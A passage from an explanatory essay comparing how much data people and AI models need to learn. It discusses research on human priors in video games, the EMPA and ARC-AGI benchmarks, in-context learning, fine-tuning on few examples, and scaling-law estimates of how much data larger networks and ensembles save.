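The genome's size limits what people can inherit, but it doesn't show how much their prior knowledge helps them. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), which Knoche cites, measured this by changing a game so that players could use less of that knowledge. The game has platforms, ladders, spikes and enemies, and the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. The researchers made versions that look different but have the same layout and the same shortest solution. They recruited 120 people online for each version and told them which keyboard keys to use but not what the goal was.

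| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textured background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
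| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors and spikes hurt saved people time in the game, but general assumptions saved them more. The most useful was that anything that stands out from its background is worth investigating, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. So many people gave up on the hardest version of the game that the researchers more than doubled the pay, and the average completion time would probably have been above 20 minutes if everyone had finished.

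Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire the most valuable assumptions first. By two months they expect objects to hold together, and at three to five months they begin to group things by similarity. At 18 to 24 months they begin to recognize particular objects quickly. The earliest assumptions are the most likely to be inherited, though a two-month-old has already spent weeks looking at things. Other knowledge, such as that keys open doors, has to be learned. So the experiment measures the combined effect of evolution and childhood, and can't separate their contributions.

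People and a learning program also played a smaller game that both could finish. People needed about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. The program, which earns extra reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict, needed about 4 million in both versions, or about 1,300 times as many as people needed in the normal one. In the larger game, hiding all the visual cues made people 11 times slower. If it had the same effect in the smaller game, people would need about 33,000 actions, and the program would still need about 120 times as many.

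On this rough calculation, the hidden cues account for one of the three orders of magnitude between people and that program. The other two could come from a better way of learning, but people in the hardest version still had plenty of prior knowledge, such as that unsupported things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that a game has a goal. The researchers struggled to finish their own game when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

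Strong assumptions can also hurt performance. In another simple game, thirty people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with human assumptions

The reverse experiment gives a machine the assumptions that people have. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces a program called EMPA and compares it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Everything on the screen was a plain coloured block, so neither the people nor the program could recognise a key or a monster by sight. People still learned most games within a few hundred moves.

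EMPA assumes that the world consists of objects that belong to types, and that events happen only when two objects touch. Each event must come from a fixed list that includes pushing, destroying and picking up. EMPA infers the most probable set of rules from its observations, then plans by simulating the game under those rules. It explores by bringing together types of object that it hasn't yet seen touch.

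The researchers scored each player by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per move. EMPA scored within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on about two thirds of the games. Double DQN, a deep-learning program that starts with no such assumptions, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

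This is weaker evidence that the human advantage lies in the prior than it looks, because EMPA's prior fits these games unusually well. All 90 games are written in a special description language, and so are EMPA's hypotheses. With ten types of object there are over 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to single one out. EMPA also receives a list of the objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to find them in an image. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match its assumptions less closely.

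They also removed parts of EMPA while leaving its assumptions about objects in place. It won about as many games as Double DQN did when it explored at random instead of running deliberate experiments, or when it lacked the shortcuts that guide its planning. So besides assumptions about objects, a player needs a good way to use what it knows to decide what to try next.

When a reader cited EMPA in support of Knoche, Byrnes objected that it isn't a deep-learning system, so it provides no evidence about deep learning's sample efficiency. Another reader replied that it does, because it shows that known algorithms can match people once they have informative priors, which suggests that people don't need a special learning algorithm either. Byrnes is right that EMPA doesn't show that a neural network could hold such a prior or use it well, but the result does weaken any argument that infers an unknown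 learning algorithm solely from how fast people learn. Still, the researchers wrote EMPA's prior by hand for a tiny artificial world, and nobody knows how to write one for the real world.

### Putting a prior into a neural network

Byrnes's objection would matter less if a neural network could acquire a useful prior. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a network a prior for language. They began with a probabilistic model that generates artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule such as "one or more copies of AB". The model generates simple rules more often than complicated ones. In each round, they drew a language from the model, trained a copy of the network on some of its strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting parameters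 so that the next copy would learn that language better.

The prepared network was tested on 56 artificial languages that had been left out of its preparation. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as a symbolic program with a similar prior built in. The prepared network came close to the symbolic program, even though it had the same design and learning procedure as the standard network.

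The benefit almost vanished on real language. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts unseen text better. The standard network scored 19.75 and the prepared one 19.67. Preparation helped more when data was scarce, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text. It also made the full-sized network better at sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which resemble the repeated patterns in the artificial languages.

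*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network did not acquire a prior. A true prior counts against unlikely rules for as long as the learner is learning. The 25,000 rounds of preparation only moved the network's starting point, and McCoy and Griffiths then stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained one of the prepared networks for longer, it began to fit its examples too closely, and its predictions for other strings got worse.

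They also object that the original scoring considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. One language consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As, the prepared network had a perfect score. It predicted the end of the string correctly up to 38 As, an achievement given that this is more than twice the length of any example, but it failed on every longer string. A learner that had found the rule would have been right for any number. The tenfold saving therefore seems real for common cases, but much of it comes from a favourable starting point rather than a lasting preference for simple rules.

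In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) got a larger benefit on real text. Before pretraining, they trained language models to predict how patterns on a small grid of cells would develop. Each cell changes according to its neighbours, following a rule set by a small random neural network. The rule differs for every sequence, so a model can predict well only by working it out from the earlier part of the sequence. The data contains no language or facts about the world.

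The researchers trained models on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on text as usual. With the grid patterns first, the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, reached the standard model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast, and its own final perplexity was 6 per cent lower. The standard model trained on 98 billion tokens, so the model that started with grid patterns needed only about 61 billion to match it, including the patterns. In a separate comparison, the patterns worked better as preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

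Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. Some components in these models attend to earlier occurrences of a repeated pattern, and models trained on the grids had 22 times as many of them as untrained models. Lee and colleagues conclude that the trained models had learned a general way of inferring rules from context.

This result also bears on whether something as small as the genome can hold a useful prior. A short program can generate all 164 million tokens, yet training on them reduced the text needed by some 37 billion tokens, so a useful prior can be very small. However, the researchers haven't tested the method on anything near the trillions of tokens that leading models use, and a 1.6-fold improvement barely narrows a 100,000-fold gap.

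### A newborn and a network with the same view

Unlike the experiments above, *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) compares machines with animals that have only just begun to see, in this case chicks. In the original animal study, chicks hatched in the dark and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, they had to tell it from an unfamiliar object, often from angles they had never seen. They did well, spending more time near the familiar object.

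Pandey and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a simulated chick's point of view. They used these to train vision transformers, networks that process images much as language models process text. The networks had no built-in knowledge of objects or space. The main training rule was to give similar representations to images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other, on the assumption that the world changes little in that time. On the recognition test, networks of every size did at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the larger ones.

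The researchers gave the networks the same surroundings as the chicks, but not the same number of images. They estimate that a chick processes about 430,000 images in its first day, or roughly 3 million in a week. The networks had far fewer different images but went through them 100 times, for 8 million presentations in all. As with Coral's model, whether the networks needed more data than the chicks depends on whether repeated images count.

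The networks also had help in the test. The researchers added a final layer and trained it on labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 viewing angles. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. Pandey and colleagues report that the networks still performed about as well as the chicks when the final layer was trained on pictures from only one angle. With no labels, the networks did better than chance, a much weaker result.

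With those reservations, the experiment suggests that recognising an object from new angles doesn't require inherited knowledge of objects. A simple assumption about time and a rich stream of images may be enough. This weakens both the case that evolution explains this ability and the claim that neural networks always need a lot of data. Inheritance could still have helped the chicks in other ways. For instance, they have an inborn tendency to stay close to the first object they see, which gives them plenty of practice at looking at it.

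### Knowledge or a way of learning

How much of the human advantage comes from the prior seems to depend on the task. In simple video games, the prior accounts for at least a factor of ten, and EMPA shows that the right assumptions, used well, can be enough to match people. On ordinary English, attempts to give a network a general prior have reduced the data needed by well under half. Nobody has yet given a language model anything like an infant's assumptions about objects and people, so these results show the limits only of the priors researchers have tried, and a better one could help far more.

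"Prior" also has two meanings in the evolution argument. If evolution gave people knowledge, such as the expectation that objects hold together, then a model can learn the same thing from data during pretraining, and a developer has to do that training only once. If evolution gave people a better way of learning, more pretraining with today's methods may never provide it. McCoy and Griffiths make a similar distinction, calling pretraining a form of learning and their own procedure learning to learn. They found that ordinary pretraining didn't work well as a way of giving the network their chosen prior.

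McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that people acquired their priors for language this way, but evolution resembles their procedure more than it resembles pretraining. Selection favoured brains that did well after learning from their surroundings, just as their procedure favoured starting points from which a copy of the model learned well. Pretraining adjusts a model only to predict the next token. It can still teach a model to learn, because picking up a pattern from earlier in a document often makes the next token easier to predict, but the resulting ability won't necessarily be as general as a person's.

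If pretraining fully replaced evolution, a pretrained model would need about as little data as an educated adult to master a new skill. Patel's evidence about expert training data suggests that it often needs far more. A pretrained model already has some knowledge, so a blank start can't explain the difference, but gaps in what it learned during pretraining could.

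## What learning from a few examples shows

To test how much more data a pretrained model needs to learn a new task, researchers give it a few examples, either in the prompt (in-context learning) or through fine-tuning.

### Learning inside a prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced GPT-3 and made in-context learning famous. When asked to restore words that had stray punctuation or spaces between the letters, GPT-3 got 8 per cent right with only an instruction and 67 per cent when the prompt also contained solved examples. Examples also raised its accuracy at adding three-digit numbers from 34 to 80 per cent. Even with examples, it got only 9 per cent right on five-digit numbers, so it hadn't learned addition the way a schoolchild does.

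Suppose a model has to continue the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; early,". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these through its layers. In each layer, attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. By the last layer, the numbers at the final position reflect both the word "early" and the relation between the words in the earlier pairs, and the network converts them into a high probability for "late". Without the two pairs, those numbers would be different and the model might continue with "in the morning". The examples change only these temporary numbers, called activations.

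In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd and colleagues isolated part of this change. They averaged the outputs of a few attention components over many prompts that gave pairs of opposites as examples, producing a single list of numbers. When they added this list to the model's activations during a prompt with no examples, the model still produced an opposite, so the list had captured which task the examples demonstrated.

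### Recognising a task or learning one

Researchers disagree about whether a model learns anything new from such examples. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued in 2021 that it mostly works out which familiar task the prompt contains. In their account, the model behaves as if it were calculating

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | question, task) × P(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks it met in pretraining. This can take very few examples. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely tasks, and each example is ten times as probable under the right task as under any of the others. The odds start at 999 to 1 against the right task, and after five examples they are about 100 to 1 in favour. But no number of examples will help if the right task isn't among the thousand.

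Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) found good evidence for this account. They replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on a range of classification tasks barely fell. The models apparently used the examples to identify the topic, the format and the possible answers, and could already do the rest.

The rival account is that the network has learned a learning procedure, which it runs on the examples. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022) showed that a simple attention layer can do this. Take a learner that predicts y by multiplying the inputs x by a set of weights, all of which start at zero. After one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), its prediction for a new x is

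η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is the size of the step. A simplified attention layer computes Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q), where kᵢ and vᵢ come from the earlier positions and q from the current one. If kᵢ is xᵢ, vᵢ is ηyᵢ and q is x, the two expressions are identical. The layer has then done a step of training without any change to its own parameters. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that small networks trained on such problems ended up with very similar calculations.

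It is much less clear whether large language models do this with real text. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that changing the order of the examples in a prompt can change a model's answer, but doesn't affect a gradient step that uses all the examples at once. But Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found that large models follow examples with systematically reversed labels, such as "negative" for a glowing review, which a model that only recognised familiar tasks would struggle to do. Small models mostly ignored the reversal.

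Both accounts could be partly right, and both are compatible with a model needing little additional data for each additional task. They differ over tasks that were missing from pretraining, which a model could not do by recognition alone.

### A language from one book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online, so a model can hardly have learned it in pretraining. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. One person learned from the same materials, which makes this an unusually fair comparison of how much additional data a person and a model need to learn something new.

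"A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book" scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters they shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same book scored 51.6 and 57.0. Models at the time had trouble fitting the whole book into a prompt. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in all of it and roughly matched the person when translating into Kalamang, but still did worse than the person when translating into English.

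The models don't seem to have used the book as the person did. Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the grammar's explanations from its example sentences and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. They also got comparable results by fine-tuning a small translation model on the sentences. So the models learned something new to them from very little text, but there was no good evidence that they could learn a rule by reading an explanation of it. Newer models may be better at this.

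### From the prompt to the parameters

Learning from a prompt is often more flexible than fine-tuning on the same text. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared the two using invented facts, such as that one made-up animal is more dangerous than another. With the facts in the prompt, the model could nearly always reverse the comparison and say which animal was less dangerous. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it mostly couldn't, although it did better with some reversals that belonged to a larger set of connected facts. The researchers partly fixed this by having the model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data, which is another way of using more computing power to reduce the data needed.

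Fine-tuning on very little data can produce large gains. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked solutions, and its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 other problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on about 1,200 problems gave the same result.

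"One example" here means one problem, which the model attempted many times. Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times for each training step, and the model made eight attempts at each copy, so a thousand steps would involve about a million attempts. They estimate that most of the gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form, and only 8.6 percentage points came from anything else.

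This training probably taught the model little mathematics and instead made it more likely to use methods it already had. One of the problems that worked well comes down to finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the dataset gave the answer as 12.8. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found that a related model improved by about 21 percentage points when they rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct ones. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so the gain depended on what the model had learned in pretraining.

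Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Models that had been through reinforcement learning beat the models they started from when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when each had hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely, at least in the models of early 2025. But the difference between learning a new skill and becoming more reliable at an existing one is partly a matter of degree. A model that finds a proof once in a million attempts can't prove the theorem in any useful sense, so training that makes it succeed every time has added something valuable.

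The distinction matters for sample efficiency because bringing out a skill will always seem to take little data. The model learned the skill from pretraining data, which nobody counts again.

### Puzzles with a few examples each

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test whether AI systems can learn things they couldn't have learned in pretraining. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30.

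*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, reports that language models which answer immediately still do badly even on the first set, ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose from late 2024, when models began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

These scores may not show how well the models learn from three or four pairs, because the models may already have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that they have, whether or not their developers intended it. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful reasoning, which could produce millions of examples. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC,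 but the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

Another dispute is whether the puzzles measure learning or visual perception. People see a grid as a picture, while a language model usually reads it as a string of numbers. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each puzzle as an image to be transformed and used a standard vision network. They grouped neighbouring pixels together and placed the grids at random positions and sizes on a larger canvas, which teaches the network that a shape stays the same when it moves or grows. They trained the network on ARC data alone, then briefly on each new puzzle's examples. It solved 60.4 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, close to the average person's score. Liu and Shang (2026), in *RoSeViT*, raised this to 62.6 per cent by separating the part of the network that infers the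 rule from the part that draws the answer.

Li and Xu (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, found that an ordinary vision network failed on most ARC puzzles, even with a million examples of each, until they changed how it represented positions and objects. So at least part of the human advantage over early language models came from prior assumptions about space and objects.

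Still, Hu and colleagues haven't shown that priors explain all of the difference between people and AI. Their network had to train on the ARC collection first, whereas people solve the puzzles without practice. The average human score is also well below what a capable person can achieve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

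The small networks do show that deep learning doesn't always need much data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training one from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half on a single gaming GPU. It scored only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is harder. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition.

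### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is a better test of marginal data need because it measures how much experience a player uses. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable things such as keys, but kept objects, gravity and simple geometry. Players therefore can't use some of the knowledge that helped people in Dubey's video game, but they can still use the general assumptions about objects that helped more.

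The score for each level depends on the square of the ratio of human actions to the model's actions. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it takes 50, it scores 4 per cent, and beyond that the foundation stops the run to save money. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Because any completed level earns at least 4 per cent, the model can have completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted so that later levels count for more.

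The foundation compared this with a human score of 100 per cent, which is misleading because it means only that at least two people finished each game. In *momom2's shortform*, a reader of the paper calls the contrast between the two scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of their 342 attempts (42 per cent) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so on hard levels it describes a better-than-average player.

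Low motivation may explain some of the failures. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes this point about ARC-AGI-2, the previous test, and puts the average human score at about 53 per cent instead of the listed 100. Participants had 90 minutes, which gave them an incentive to skip hard puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 participants had the same incentive, since they earned an extra $5 for each game they solved.

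Six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, a model overtook the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on the 55 games the foundation uses to test commercial models. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Luck can't explain this, because the designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The result is stronger than it looks because the baseline leaves out the people who failed.

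Models tend either to fail a game or, once they have grasped how it works, to play it about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected them to need far more exploration than people even when they won. Astra kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. This used a lot of computation. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

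This is the best evidence that a trained model can learn something new from as little additional data as people need. Developers may still have trained on thousands of similar games after seeing the public ones, though the foundation tried to guard against this by giving the private games different mechanics. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 89 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.82 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Either practice on the older puzzles doesn't carry over to the games, or learning by exploration requires a more capable model.

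The games also bear on whether training adds a skill or brings out one the model already has. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, changed only the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and keeps. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent with this harness and 13 per cent without it. The model evidently already had the ability to learn the games in July, when the official scores were still low.

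A harness can also contain the designer's understanding of particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another, which only 2 of 14 people had finished. Zeng and colleagues' method is more general, since the model has to discover the rules itself. Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar problem, because a low score may reflect the harness more than the model.

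### After the session ends

A model loses what it learns in its prompt when the session ends, unless something saves it. Even within a session, its performance depends a lot on what it can keep. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra's best score there was 62.7 per cent. The 99.9 per cent came from a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning preserved. By December, according to Faisal, the best score under the standard harness was 81.2 per cent, from Claude Fable 5.2.

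Saved notes can carry a game's rules into another session but not a skill that takes long practice, just as written notes can't teach Patel's saxophone students to play. Training can instead put the new knowledge into the model's parameters, but Lampinen's results suggest that the model may then use it less flexibly. What a person works out in an afternoon usually stays with them in a usable form, whereas a model that needs only a little new data in one session needs it again in the next. How models might keep learning after release is also a safety question.

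AI companies also still buy a great deal of expert data, as Patel stresses. In October 2025 Mercor, one supplier, said it was paying more than 30,000 experts a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That is roughly 17,000 hours of work a day, or the full-time work of about 2,000 people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel expects suppliers' combined revenue to reach tens of billions of dollars a year soon. If a few examples in a prompt were enough to teach a model to draft a securities filing, companies would have little reason to spend this much.

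However, these purchases don't measure how much data a model needs. The experts cover many skills at once, and companies may buy more data than necessary because being late costs them more than the data does. Some of the data is also used to test models. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in ten cases, a developer needs about 29 test cases without a failure. For less than one failure in a thousand, the developer needs about 3,000. Even if a system learned perfectly from one example, showing that it was this reliable would take just as many tests. An employer can hire an accountant without testing them on 3,000 sets of books by relying on their qualifications and on their being much like other people.

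Checking can't account for all of it, because the experts also write answers for the models to learn from. Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 are also unusually easy to learn in a prompt. Their rules never change, each action has an immediate, visible result, and a person can finish most of them in minutes. The foundation itself says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A job such as auditing a company has thousands of exceptions, and a mistake may go unnoticed for a year.

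The best models therefore now need about as much additional data as a person, or less, to learn short tasks with stable rules and quick feedback. They still appear to need much more than a person to gain lasting and reliable skill in a complicated job, though nobody knows how much more.

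## Whether language models are learning more from each word

Pretraining accounts for nearly all of the gap in data between models and people. DeepSeek's largest model trained on about 118,000 times as many tokens as a person encounters by adulthood, based on Patel's estimate of words per hour. The ratio would shrink if models could reach the same pretraining loss from fewer tokens, which a larger network or a better training method can make possible. Better text also reduces the number of tokens needed, but it doesn't make the model better at learning from the same text.

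### What a larger network would save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that even an infinitely large network would cut the data needed to reach the same loss by only about a factor of ten. Patel is responding to the suggestion that today's models are too small, and that making them ten or a hundred times larger might make them as efficient as people, since bigger networks need less data. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters.

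This reply relies on the best-known scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, then used the results to set the constants in the earlier formula for loss,

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To test the law they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the law now goes by its name.

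In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fitted it badly. The DeepMind paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
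| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

For Chinchilla's compute, the corrected constants give an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind built. The original constants give about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens.

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's parameter term is 0.082 and its data term is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.157, or about 1.97. An infinitely large network would have a parameter term of zero, so it could reach the same loss with a data term of 0.157. That would take 188 billion tokens, 7.4 times fewer than Chinchilla used.

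The general result takes only a little algebra. Training compute is proportional to N × D, and for a fixed amount of it the loss is lowest when αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. The parameter term is then β/α times the data term, so the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. An infinite network can let the data term grow to that total, which divides the data needed by

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This factor is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, both a little below Patel's ten. Going only from 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion would save a factor of about four.

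However, many developers don't use the combination of network size and text that minimizes training compute. A small network takes less compute each time somebody uses it, so it can be worth training on far more text than the formula gives. In 2024 Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

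Consider a model with 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter for its training compute, which means a tenth of the parameters and ten times the tokens. Its parameter term is much larger than its data term, so making the network infinite saves a lot more data. The factor becomes

(1 + (β/α) × 10^(α+β))^(1/β)

or 204 with the original constants and 163 with the corrected ones. None of these factors comes from a published source. They are new calculations from the published constants.

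By the same formula, a network four to five times bigger would achieve most of the larger saving without being close to infinite. It would match the overtrained model's loss with about a twenty-third of the text and a fifth of the training compute. The developer used the extra text and compute to get a model that was cheaper to run, so the amount of text used is weak evidence of how much was needed to reach that loss.

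It is hard to tell which case is closer to today's leading models. DeepSeek's largest model trained on about 21 tokens for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio. But it uses only a small share of those parameters for each token, and it looks heavily overtrained if one counts only that share.

None of these factors deserves much trust, because they extrapolate the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it. The largest network in the fit had 16 billion parameters, and no run combined an enormous network with very little text. The formula assumes that the data term is the same for networks of every size, which might not be true under those conditions. A huge network might find patterns that a small one can't represent, which would make the real saving larger, or it might mostly memorise the text, which would make the saving smaller. Hoffmann's models also saw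 each piece of text only once, so we can't use the fit to predict what happens when developers repeat text.

If the 204-fold saving is accurate, DeepSeek's model would still need about 580 times as much text as a person encounters, so Patel is probably right that size alone won't close the gap. But if a model is overtrained, its size could explain far more of the gap than Patel's factor of ten.

### Getting more from the same text

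Researchers have tested more directly how little text a model needs when computing power is plentiful. The simplest way to save text is to repeat it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted a formula to the benefit of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. By their formula, four passes through a text help a model about as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 11 times as much fresh text, and the limit for any number of passes is about 16 times.

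The limit comes from overfitting. A network that keeps seeing the same sentences begins to memorise them, and its loss on new text stops falling and then rises. Techniques that discourage this are called regularisation. The most common one, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero. Patterns that recur throughout the text do this much more reliably than the quirks of one sentence.

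In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues trained language models on 200 million tokens with no limit on computation. They found that the best weight decay was about 30 times stronger than usual, and that with it, larger networks kept improving instead of overfitting.

They then added an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Each network predicts the next token, and the ensemble averages their probabilities. If two networks give the correct token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their losses are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61, which average 0.92. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. An ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. The improvement is greatest where the members disagree, and networks that have memorised different chance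 details of the text disagree often.

Kim and colleagues estimate that a model combining repetition, regularisation, larger networks and ensembles could match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. This is a projected limit for infinitely many, infinitely large networks, so nobody has trained a model that reaches it. They also trained a single network to imitate an ensemble eight times its size, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit. In a separate test, they gave an existing model further training on mathematical text, and their methods reduced the data needed by a factor of 17.5.

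The research group Q Labs turned the same problem into an open contest called NanoGPT Slowrun, which fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and sets no limit on computation. In March 2026 Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model trained on 100 million tokens would have only 5 million parameters, so the ensemble was 3,600 times the recommended size. The contestants used strong regularisation and trained each new network partly to imitate the one before it. They also kept training the networks after their individual losses began to rise, because the ensemble was still improving.

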